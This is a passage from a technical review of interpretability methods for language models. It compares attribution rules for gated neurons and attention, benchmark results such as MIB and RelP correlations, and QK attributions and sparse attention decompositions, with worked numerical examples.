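| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The scores are averages over 100 prompts. Compared with TopK in each layer, the new rule improves reconstruction by only half a percentage point but raises the replacement score by 0.04. The comparison with JumpReLU is less convincing evidence about the original recipe, because 41% of Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU features had stopped firing and they used a different sparsity penalty from Ameisen and colleagues. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, found that JumpReLU worked best for CLTs on GPT-2.

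Fixing the number of active features also allows a simpler decoder that computes only with those features, which made each training step 2.9 times faster in a test on 128 GPUs. Speed matters because quality improves slowly as the number of features grows. The unexplained variance was proportional to the number of features raised to the power −0.16, so doubling the features cuts it by about 11%. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes tested, halving the 27% of variance left unexplained would take about 76 times as many features. Even with the best rule, more than a third of the influence on the logit in these graphs comes from error nodes.

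### Graphs for targets other than a logit

The graphs described so far explain why one token became likely. A model can also represent something that doesn't show up in the next token. If a harassment report quotes an abusive message and continues with "The platform", the model may predict "removed". A graph for "removed" explains why the model predicted that word, but not how it recognised the abuse.

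Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, therefore use the score of a linear probe as the target. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect a concept such as toxicity. Its score is

S = θ · x(ℓ)

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and θ is the direction that the probe learned. A logit is also a dot product, between the final stream and a row of the unembedding matrix, so the probe direction can take that row's place as the end point of the graph. The rest of the construction stays the same. Palit and colleagues call this concept-targeted attribution.

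They built a probe graph and a logit graph for each prompt, using CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, and then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two. For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the logit graph changed the next token every time but changed the score by less than 1. So a graph for the next token can miss most of the features behind a concept.

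The separation was much weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases, while removing the features shared by both graphs lowered it to 2.9. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe-only features barely changed the truthfulness score. Palit and colleagues suggest that truthfulness is represented in a more distributed way and overlaps with the features that determine the next token.

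## Which linear treatment of a gate works best

A gated neuron's activation is a = SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are both read from the residual stream. Ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and frozen gates each replace this product with a linear function of g and u, but they divide the credit between g and u differently. An example with one neuron can show how much the methods disagree but not which is better, so researchers compare the methods' scores with the effects of real interventions.

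### One neuron under six treatments

Suppose g = 1 and u = 2. Since σ(1) = 0.731, SiLU(g) is also 0.731 and the activation is 1.462. The table gives the credit under each reading, with zero as the baseline.

| Treatment | Credit to g | Credit to u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1.855 | 1.462 | 3.317 |
| σ(g) frozen, no halving | 1.462 | 1.462 | 2.924 |
| Gradient halved, nothing frozen | 0.928 | 0.731 | 1.659 |
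| σ(g) frozen, half rule | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.462 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.803 | 0.659 | 1.462 |
| All of SiLU(g) frozen | 0 | 1.462 | 1.462 |

Activation times gradient uses the neuron's slope at the current point. The slope of SiLU at g = 1 is 0.928, so g gets 0.928 × 2 ≈ 1.855. This credit would be correct if the slope stayed the same down to zero, but SiLU gets flatter on the way, and each reading's slope also depends on the other reading.

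Freezing σ(g) replaces the tangent of the curve with the straight line from the origin to the current point, which has a slope of 0.731. Each reading's credit is then exactly how much the neuron's activation would drop if that reading alone were zero. Setting either reading to zero makes the whole product zero, so both get a credit of 1.462, and the credits sum to twice the activation.

The half rule treats g and u equally. Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff, give the same split. Whichever of the two is raised from zero last gets all 1.462, so averaging over both orders gives each 0.731.

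Integrated gradients raises both readings from zero together. The credit of u is the integral of 2 × SiLU(t) from t = 0 to t = 1, which is 0.659. If σ(g) were constant, g would get the same credit. But σ(g) rises from 0.5 to 0.731 along the path, and integrated gradients adds the effect of that rise, 0.144, to g's credit.

The remaining two treatments also differ in what they do with σ(g). Freezing all of SiLU(g) gives g no credit. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, freezes nothing and halves the gradient. This corrects for the product but not for the slope of SiLU, so the credits sum to 13% more than the activation.

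Three of the six treatments conserve credit, and the credit they assign to g ranges from 0 to 0.803. Conservation is not enough to choose among these three, because any two numbers that sum to 1.462 satisfy it.

### How closely RelP follows real patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching (AtP in the table) and relevance patching (RelP) with activation patching on indirect object identification (IOI). They used 100 pairs of prompts, where the second prompt in each pair swaps the two names, and measured the difference between the logits of the two answers. They then correlated each method's scores with the true effects of patching the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. A correlation of 1 means that the scores are exactly proportional to the true effects.

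| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
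| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where both methods were accurate. The gains were largest for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching scores were essentially uncorrelated with the true effects, while RelP scores had a correlation of 0.96.

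These results are better evidence for freezing norms and activation curves than for the half rule. The GPT-2 and Pythia models improved the most, but they have no gated MLPs, so the half rule does not apply to them. Their average correlation for MLP outputs rose from 0.35 to 0.97, compared with a rise from 0.70 to 0.85 in the three gated models. RelP was least accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the table, so we can't assume that its accuracy in small models carries over to large ones.

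Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If every score were twice as large as the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. The test therefore can't show whether a unit with a RelP score of 2 changes the logit difference by 2.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The IOI test covers one task and patches one thing at a time. The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whole circuits on several tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the easy and hard sets of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the circuit scores cover 11 combinations of model and task.

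Each method scores the edges between attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It replaces everything outside the circuit with its values from a paired prompt and measures circuit faithfulness f. Two scores summarise the results over the share k of edges kept:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

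CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well a method's circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If all of a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.3, because they left out components that work against the right answer, its CPR would be 1.3 and its CMD 0.3. If they all had a faithfulness of 0.7, its CPR would fall to 0.7 but its CMD would still be 0.3. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CMD for researchers who want to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour.

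Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with at least 20% of the edges account for 80% of the range of k, and those with less than 1% account for a hundredth of it, so a method could be excellent at finding circuits of 50 edges and gain almost nothing on either score. The weight on large circuits also explains why random circuits get a CMD of about 0.75. Their faithfulness is near 0 at every size up to half the edges, which contributes 0.5. Between half the edges and all of them, the benchmark interpolates linearly from 0 to 1, which adds 0.25.

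The benchmark includes two versions of integrated gradients. EAP-IG-inputs, from Hanna and colleagues, blends the embeddings of the two prompts. EAP-IG-activations blends a layer's activations directly, so it needs separate runs for every layer. Arora and colleagues note that the most principled extension of integrated gradients to internal units is a third method, conductance. It multiplies the gradient at each step by the unit's change in that step, while EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient by the unit's total change.

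The difference matters when a unit changes unevenly along the path. Suppose a unit stays at 0 for the first half, where the gradient with respect to it is 0, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 2. Conductance gives 2 × 1 = 2. EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change of 1, which gives 1.

Mueller and colleagues published scores for the gradient methods, Arora and colleagues added RelP, and Edin and colleagues added GIM, which also corrects for the attention softmax. The first two columns of numbers in the table are averages over the five tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last is the average over all 11 combinations.

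| Method | CMD, Llama (lower is better) | CPR, Llama (higher is better) | CPR, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| EAP (ordinary gradient) | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.16 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| RelP | 0.08 | not reported | not reported |
| GIM | similar to EAP-IG | 1.66 | 2.13 |

On CMD, RelP has no clear advantage over the ordinary gradient. Arora and colleagues describe it as the best attribution method on the benchmark, and it has the best or equal best score on three of the five tasks. But two of those are IOI and arithmetic, where several methods score 0.01 or less, leaving little room to improve. RelP did better than EAP on the hard ARC questions (0.15 against 0.18), but worse on the easy ones (0.15 against 0.11) and on the colour questions (0.11 against 0.09). The RelP figures are also for the best-performing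 of several variants.

On CPR, GIM is far ahead and beats EAP-IG-inputs on all 11 combinations. On CMD, it is only about as good as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, since CPR uses the signs of the scores and CMD ignores them. We can't tell from the published results whether GIM or RelP finds better circuits, because Arora and colleagues report only CMD and Edin and colleagues leave RelP out of their comparison.

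Exact patching of every edge did not always produce the best circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 Small it had the best CMD, 0.02, but on IOI in Qwen 2.5 it scored 0.49, compared with 0.15 for EAP and 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues offer two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures the effect of removing one edge at a time, which can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing thousands together.

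They also trained a small model to implement a known circuit, so they could check the edges directly. In that model, EAP-IG-activations ranked a true edge above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 73% for EAP and 71% for EAP-IG-inputs. Exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than random. This is only one artificial model, but it is another sign that matching the results of single patches is a different goal from finding the right circuit.

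### Whether RelP and integrated gradients pick the same neurons

Circuit scores for heads and MLP layers reveal little about individual neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP on prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" to find the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, which has 131,072 MLP neurons. As a check, they computed integrated gradients over eight steps between a neuron's activation on the paired prompt and its activation on the original. In the fully trained model, the two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons. The team pruned its final circuit using real interventions, and all 18 neurons in that circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings.

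This is good evidence that freezing curves, norms and attention patterns identifies much the same top neurons as averaging along a path, in less time. RelP took about 40 seconds per token position, and integrated gradients took about two minutes. But Pythia's MLPs have no gates, so the result does not test the half rule.

Two attribution methods may agree on the top-ranked neurons but disagree further down the ranking. Yao and colleagues' version of RelP blocks the gradient through later MLPs. It shared 42 of its top 50 neurons with a variant that lets the gradient through, but only 356 of its top 1,024.

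Li and Subramani, who found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the scores of EAP-IG and RelP, also compared circuits of neurons. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 16% of their combined neurons. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they used models with gated MLPs, ran integrated gradients along blended prompts, and started the circuits from the top 10% of neurons on each example, which is more than 20,000 neurons. The two studies' results are compatible if the methods agree on a few strong neurons and disagree on the many weaker ones. That explanation works less well for heads and MLP layers, where the methods also disagreed, because these number only in the hundreds or low thousands.

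At least one conclusion was the same with EAP-IG and RelP. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy more than removing other tasks' circuits did. The difference was 29 percentage points with EAP-IG and 27 with RelP.

### Why the wrong slope can give better predictions

A modified gradient can predict interventions better than the true gradient because a derivative describes very small changes, and most interventions are large. Suppose an earlier unit supplies some share of our example neuron's readings, and we delete that unit. The table compares the actual drop in the neuron's activation with four estimates.

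| What the earlier unit supplies | Real drop | Gradient | σ(g) frozen, no halving | Half rule | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of g and all of u | 1.462 | 3.317 | 2.924 | 1.462 | 1.462 |
| All of g, none of u | 1.462 | 1.855 | 1.462 | 0.731 | 0.803 |
| None of g, all of u | 1.462 | 1.462 | 1.462 | 0.731 | 0.659 |
| 1% of g and 1% of u | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

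The half rule is exact when one unit supplies all of both factors in a product. It gives half the true effect when the unit feeds only one factor. It also gives about half when the unit supplies 1% of each factor, a case where the ordinary gradient is nearly exact. Edin and colleagues call their own halving an oversimplification because the residual stream is a sum of many components' outputs, and a single component may contribute much more to one factor than to the other.

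The surplus in unhalved gradients compounds along a path, so it can change the ranking of units, which an error by a constant factor would not. In the example, the surplus is a factor of 2.27 for one neuron and about 60 for five in a row. A path straight to the logit has a factor of 1, so the ordinary gradient, unlike conserving rules, can rank an early unit with long paths far above a late unit that matters more.

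Freezing the curve may also remove noise from inactive neurons. A GELU neuron with an input of −1 has a slope of −0.083, so a gradient reverses the sign of any credit that passes through the neuron. The frozen slope is positive, at 0.159. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the failures of attribution patching to noisy gradients in deep networks, and these sign reversals could be one source of the noise, though they did not test this.

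Another reason applies to tests of whole circuits, which remove many parts together. If one head supplies all of g and another supplies all of u, deleting either head or both removes 1.462. The half rule credits each head with 0.731, which adds up to the joint effect, while the unhalved credits add up to twice as much. A conserving rule can therefore estimate single patches poorly and still be a good guide to which parts to keep. This argument doesn't explain the IOI correlations, because those patches were made one at a time.

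These modified gradients may be tuned to the tests on which they succeed. RelP's rules vary by architecture and research team. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the rules takes extra work for each model, and that they tested only small and medium models on standard tasks with single-token answers. Edin and colleagues say they developed their softmax correction empirically. They set its one adjustable parameter using Gemma 2 2B on two datasets, both of which were among the six they later used to compare GIM with other ways of scoring input tokens.

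The objection is stronger for the softmax correction than for the half rule. The factor of one half comes from the algebra of a product of two readings, not from a fit to data. Edin and colleagues also tested GIM without the halving. They scored input tokens, removed the top-ranked ones, and measured how far the model's prediction fell. In all 30 combinations of five gated models and six datasets, the drop was smaller without the halving, which means that GIM had found less important tokens. For Gemma 2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the drop shrank from 0.59 to 0.09. But GIM halves the gradient at two products in attention as well as at the MLP gate, and Edin and colleagues removed all three halvings together, so the result doesn't show how much the halving at the gate contributed.

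Integrated gradients remains the safer choice when a gate is closed on one prompt and open on the other. Suppose u = 2 on both prompts, and patching changes g from −4 to 4. The activation rises by 8. The gradient at g = −4 predicts a fall of 0.84, and the half rule predicts a rise of 0.14. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path and, with enough steps, gives the correct rise of 8, as it did for the ReLU earlier.

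## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen

Methods that freeze the attention pattern trace credit through what a head copies (its OV circuit) but leave out how it chooses which positions to read from (its QK circuit).

### The case for freezing

Freezing attention patterns lets researchers study what information an attention head moves before they explain why it attends to particular positions. Ameisen and colleagues adopted this approach from Elhage and colleagues and postponed explaining the attention patterns themselves.

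Freezing the attention pattern also makes a feature's direct effect through a head proportional to its activation. Without freezing, doubling the activation may not double the effect, because queries, keys and values all come from the residual stream. Hanna and Ameisen note that freezing makes the direct effects between features exact, although these effects leave out any influence a feature has on the attention patterns.

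This omission does little harm when it is obvious which position the model attends to. In the acronym example, the interesting question was how the model gets from "Digital" to the letter D, and readers can assume that it looks back at the words of the name. Ameisen and colleagues focused on case studies of this kind, but they also found many prompts where the choice of position was the main step, and they describe their graphs for those prompts as essentially useless.

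### Two prompts where attention makes the decision

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from features for the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. From these edges we can see that the model copied the word from earlier in the prompt, but not why it copied that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

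The likely mechanism is induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A head in an early layer attends to the previous token and so marks "Sally" as a word that followed "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches this mark. The mark affects the later head only through its key, so it doesn't appear in a graph with frozen patterns. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this mechanism in two-layer models by studying QK circuits, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that one could see their own result as a kind of regression.

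The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)", and directly from the "B" token. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand and found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The team proposed that the final token attends to "1945" because a "correct answer" feature is active there, and gets the letter B from that token. For the direct path from the "B" token, they suggested that the model may instead give "B" and "1945" a common label and use it to attend straight to the letter. They acknowledged that much of this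 was conjecture, because their graphs could not test it.

### Letting gradients through the softmax

The simplest way to account for which positions a head attends to is to stop freezing its attention pattern. Ordinary attribution patching and AttnLRP both send credit through the softmax to the queries and keys. As we saw earlier, this fails when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. AtP*'s query-key correction fixes that by recomputing the softmax. Edin and colleagues describe another problem, attention self-repair, which remains even if we recompute the softmax exactly.

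Self-repair occurs when a head attends to several positions that carry similar information. Suppose a head reads three tokens with attention scores of 4, 4 and 0. The first two tokens have a value of 1 and the third has a value of 0, where a value is the amount that the token would add to the logit at full weight. We can then remove the scores, separately or together, by setting them to 0:

| Scores | Attention weights | Output | Drop |
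|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.991 | – |
| 0, 4, 0 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.009 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965, 0.018, 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.009 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.324 |

Removing one of the high attention scores barely changes the output, because the softmax moves its weight to the other token with the same value. Removing both scores has about 19 times the effect of the two separate removals added together. Either score therefore looks unimportant when we test it alone, even with exact patching.

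The same thing happens to the gradient. Let z be the logit, a_j the attention score of position j, s_j its weight, and g_j = ∂z/∂s_j the gradient with respect to the weight. Edin and colleagues show that

∂z/∂a_j = s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k).

The differences g_j − g_k appear because the weights must sum to 1, so raising one score takes weight from the other positions. If weight on those positions affects the logit as much as weight on the raised one, the gain and the loss cancel. In the example, g is 1 for the first two tokens and 0 for the third. The gradient with respect to the first score is 0.495 × 0.009 = 0.0045, although the gradient with respect to its weight is 1.

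Their proposition puts a bound on the gradient. Choose a small threshold ε and call a position significant if its weight is above ε. If g is the same for all significant positions, then the gradient for any of their scores satisfies

|∂z/∂a_j| ≤ ε × s_j × Σ_k |g_j − g_k|, where k runs over the positions that are not significant.

With ε = 0.01, the bound in the example is 0.01 × 0.495 × 1 = 0.00495, just above the actual gradient. As ε goes to zero, so does the gradient. The proposition requires only that the tokens' weights have the same effect on the logit, so their value vectors can differ.

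Edin and colleagues compare the problem to a firing squad of two soldiers. If we stop only one from firing, the prisoner still dies, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither is responsible. We have to stop both to see their effect. The paper's method, GIM, therefore tries to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together.

GIM leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before it applies the softmax, which flattens the weights. The example scores become 2, 2 and 0, and the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The third token now has enough weight for the difference between its value and the others to count, and the formula gives a gradient of 0.030. Multiplying by the change of 4 in each score gives a total estimate of 0.24 for removing both, compared with 0.036 from the ordinary gradient and a true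 drop of 0.324. (The exact derivative of the softened softmax would also divide by the temperature, which gives 0.12.)

GIM freezes the normalisation divisor for a similar reason. Removing one component shrinks the vector, so normalisation enlarges what remains and partly hides the effect of the removal.

Self-repair seems to be common. Edin and colleagues looked at the most important 1% of attention weights and counted cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the logit. Every input had such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately, and GIM's softmax gradient estimated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. The counts depend on thresholds that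 Edin and colleagues chose to get discrete cases to plot.

The softmax correction matters less for GIM's overall performance. In the token-removal test from the previous section, GIM always did worse without the halving of gradients. Without the softmax correction, it did worse in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, equally well in 4 and better in 9, comparing averages to two decimal places. In a companion test that keeps only the top tokens, it did worse in 20. These tests score tokens, so they may understate the correction's benefit for finding circuits, which includes identifying the relevant queries and keys.

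The correction also assumes that a change will affect all the interacting scores at once, an assumption Edin and colleagues themselves call naive. If a patch changes only the first key in the example, the logit falls by only 0.009, and GIM's estimate of 0.12 is far too high. The right estimate depends on how many scores the change reaches, which is hard to determine for an early layer because the number of paths to the later scores grows exponentially with depth.

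### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Gradients give each unit a single number for its part in the choice. But a score depends on a match between a query and a key, so we would also like to know what matched what. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer this with QK attributions. They work with the score before the softmax, which is

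score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

where x_q is the residual stream at the reading position and x_k is the stream at the position it might read from. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of them as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. If feature i has activation a_i on the query side and feature j has activation b_j on the key side, with directions v_i and v_j, multiplying out the brackets gives

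score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms that involve a bias or an error.

An attention score can be written as a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, if the divisor in the model's normalisation step is frozen. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by position, the matrix that relates the two features also depends on the two tokens' positions.

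A variant of the Aunt Sally prompt shows why pairs are useful. The aunt is now called Mary Sue, and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features interacted with each other. With invented numbers, the grid of contributions might look like this:

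| Query side | Key side: "token after 'Mary'" | Key side: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "name of aunt/uncle" | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying each feature's activation by its gradient would give only the row and column totals, which are 3 and 2 for both. A grid with 1.8 and 1.2 in the first row and 1.2 and 0.8 in the second has the same totals, but there every query feature would interact with every key feature. The zeros in the table show that the head combines two separate tests. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong cross terms in Haiku on this prompt, though they call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification because other pairs also contributed. For example, the query-side bias interacted with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query.

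The disadvantage is the number of feature pairs. With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and read the largest.

### Which heads carried an edge

QK attributions explain one head at a time, so to explain an edge we also need to know which heads matter for it. Kamath and colleagues measure this with head loadings, the amount each head contributes to an edge.

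Head loadings are hard to compute for the transcoder graphs described earlier. Features in those graphs can be many layers apart, and at each layer in between, a signal can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, a signal has 13 options at each layer, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 routes across five layers and about 23 trillion across 12. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains of MLP features but don't reduce the number of routes through heads. One backward pass gives the total over all routes, but it is hard to work out how much each route contributes.

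The team's solution is to place features often enough that a signal passes through at most one head between them. They tried three ways to do this:

- They replaced attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using combinations of the model's own attention patterns.
- They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer and added those features to the transcoder graph.
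- They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connected features in adjacent layers using gradients.

In the first two options, reconstruction errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. Kamath and colleagues therefore chose the autoencoders on the residual stream. The edge from feature s to feature t in the next layer now has three parts, one through attention, one through the MLP and one straight down the stream. The attention part is

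Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

where h runs over the heads of one layer, O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix, and attention_h(p_s, p_t) is the weight with which the target's position reads from the source's. Each term in the sum is the loading of one head.

This choice gives up the main advantage of transcoders, because the MLP part of an edge is again a gradient that holds only for the prompt it was computed on. Kamath and colleagues accept this loss in order to explain attention, and they suggest that a search algorithm could eventually find the important paths through a transcoder graph.

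### What the pairs revealed in Haiku

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Their QK attributions suggested that the heads attended both to names in general and, more specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where those heads compute their keys. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

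The experiment probably needed so many heads because other heads make up for the loss. If one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start to. Freezing the patterns of the unchanged heads more than halved the number of heads needed for the same effect. This is also self-repair, but it happens between layers, where GIM's softmax correction can't help.

They also traced how the model came to represent "Sally" as an aunt's name. Most of the relevant edges ran through the same few heads, whose attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. They left out the role of position, which probably matters because "Sally" should attend to the nearest title when a text mentions several people with titles.

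The antonym example uses a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Haiku completes with "grand" (large). The earlier graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large" but did not explain the reversal. Head loadings showed that a limited group of heads carried these edges. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku became much less likely to say "large" and began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

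In the multiple-choice question, the heads behind the answer attended to positions with "correct answer" features. A query-side bias gave them a general tendency to do this, which was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test the mechanism, the team weakened the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens, again only on the key side. In other runs, they added these features to the tokens of option A or C. They report that the resulting changes in Haiku's answer confirmed the mechanism, so the most important part of the earlier conjecture seems to be right.

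The "correct answer" features get input from features for 1945 as the year World War II ended, and from features for the end of the war that are active on the words of the question. Kamath and colleagues could not find out how the model combines the two, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question has "red" instead. The team found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated colour, which is what they had expected. Fairly similar features on the word "banana" fed into both answers, but different attention heads carried them. Some heads, which the team calls concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads do so when they don't. A graph with frozen patterns would show "banana" leading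 to a feature for plausible statements in one case and a feature for false ones in the other, but it would not show why.

The team then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one, on the query side only, in the prompt about a yellow banana. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. For these sums, they matched the second number with a feature for sequences that go up in fives. Again, the team saw no clear sign that the model worked out the sum first.

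These are case studies on a handful of prompts in one closed model, and Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to play only these roles on other text. The interventions are still fairly strong evidence for the individual findings, because they changed only the inputs to the QK circuit and so tested where the heads attended separately from what they copied.

### Competition between positions

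QK attributions explain an attention score, but a head moves information according to the softmax weight, which also depends on every other score. A score of 5 gives a weight of 0.98 if the only competing score is 1, and 0.05 if it is 8. The same pairs of features would explain the score of 5 in both cases. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", we may also need to explain why it did not attend to "sad".

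The method calculates both positive and negative attributions for all positions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibiting pairs that matter, so they read through the lists.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) splits attention scores into contributions along a few directions and finds that some are strongly negative. Whether a head attends to a token seems to depend on the balance between a few strongly positive contributions and a few strongly negative ones. The paper traces only the positive contributions, and only for heads that put at least half their attention weight on a single token, so it doesn't explain why a head stayed inactive.

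### Replacing attention with sparse heads

Individual attention heads may be the wrong units to study. Attention superposition is when a behaviour is spread over several heads, each of which also does other things. If this is common, even a careful account of one head would mix several unrelated behaviours, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that studying heads individually could be misleading.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report evidence of attention superposition in an 18-layer Anthropic model. They trained multi-token transcoders in which each feature could use any combination of heads, and compared them with versions limited to one head per feature. The restricted versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and their features were harder to interpret. They ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

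Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain them. Jermyn and colleagues also tried two methods that might explain them. One was a replacement layer with many simple heads, trained to imitate the original layer. Some of its heads were interpretable, including a few that performed induction, but the team couldn't solve some training difficulties. The other method learned matching pairs of query and key features to reproduce a head's pattern. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features the team allowed, and the team struggled to match the original patterns closely with a reasonably small number of active features.

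Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) is a more successful attempt at the replacement layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes it as a layer of thousands of heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each Lorsa head writes along a single direction, much as a transcoder feature does. Some are cleaner and more specific versions of known heads, such as induction heads and successor heads (which map an item in a sequence to the next, such as Monday to Tuesday).

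The single output direction of a Lorsa head may not suit every behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their attention features by the heads those features used and found that group sizes formed a smooth continuum. They had expected many small groups for fixed phrases and a few large ones for copying. If attention behaviours move anywhere from one to many dimensions of information, Lorsa would have to split the larger ones among many heads, just as transcoders split "say during" among many features.

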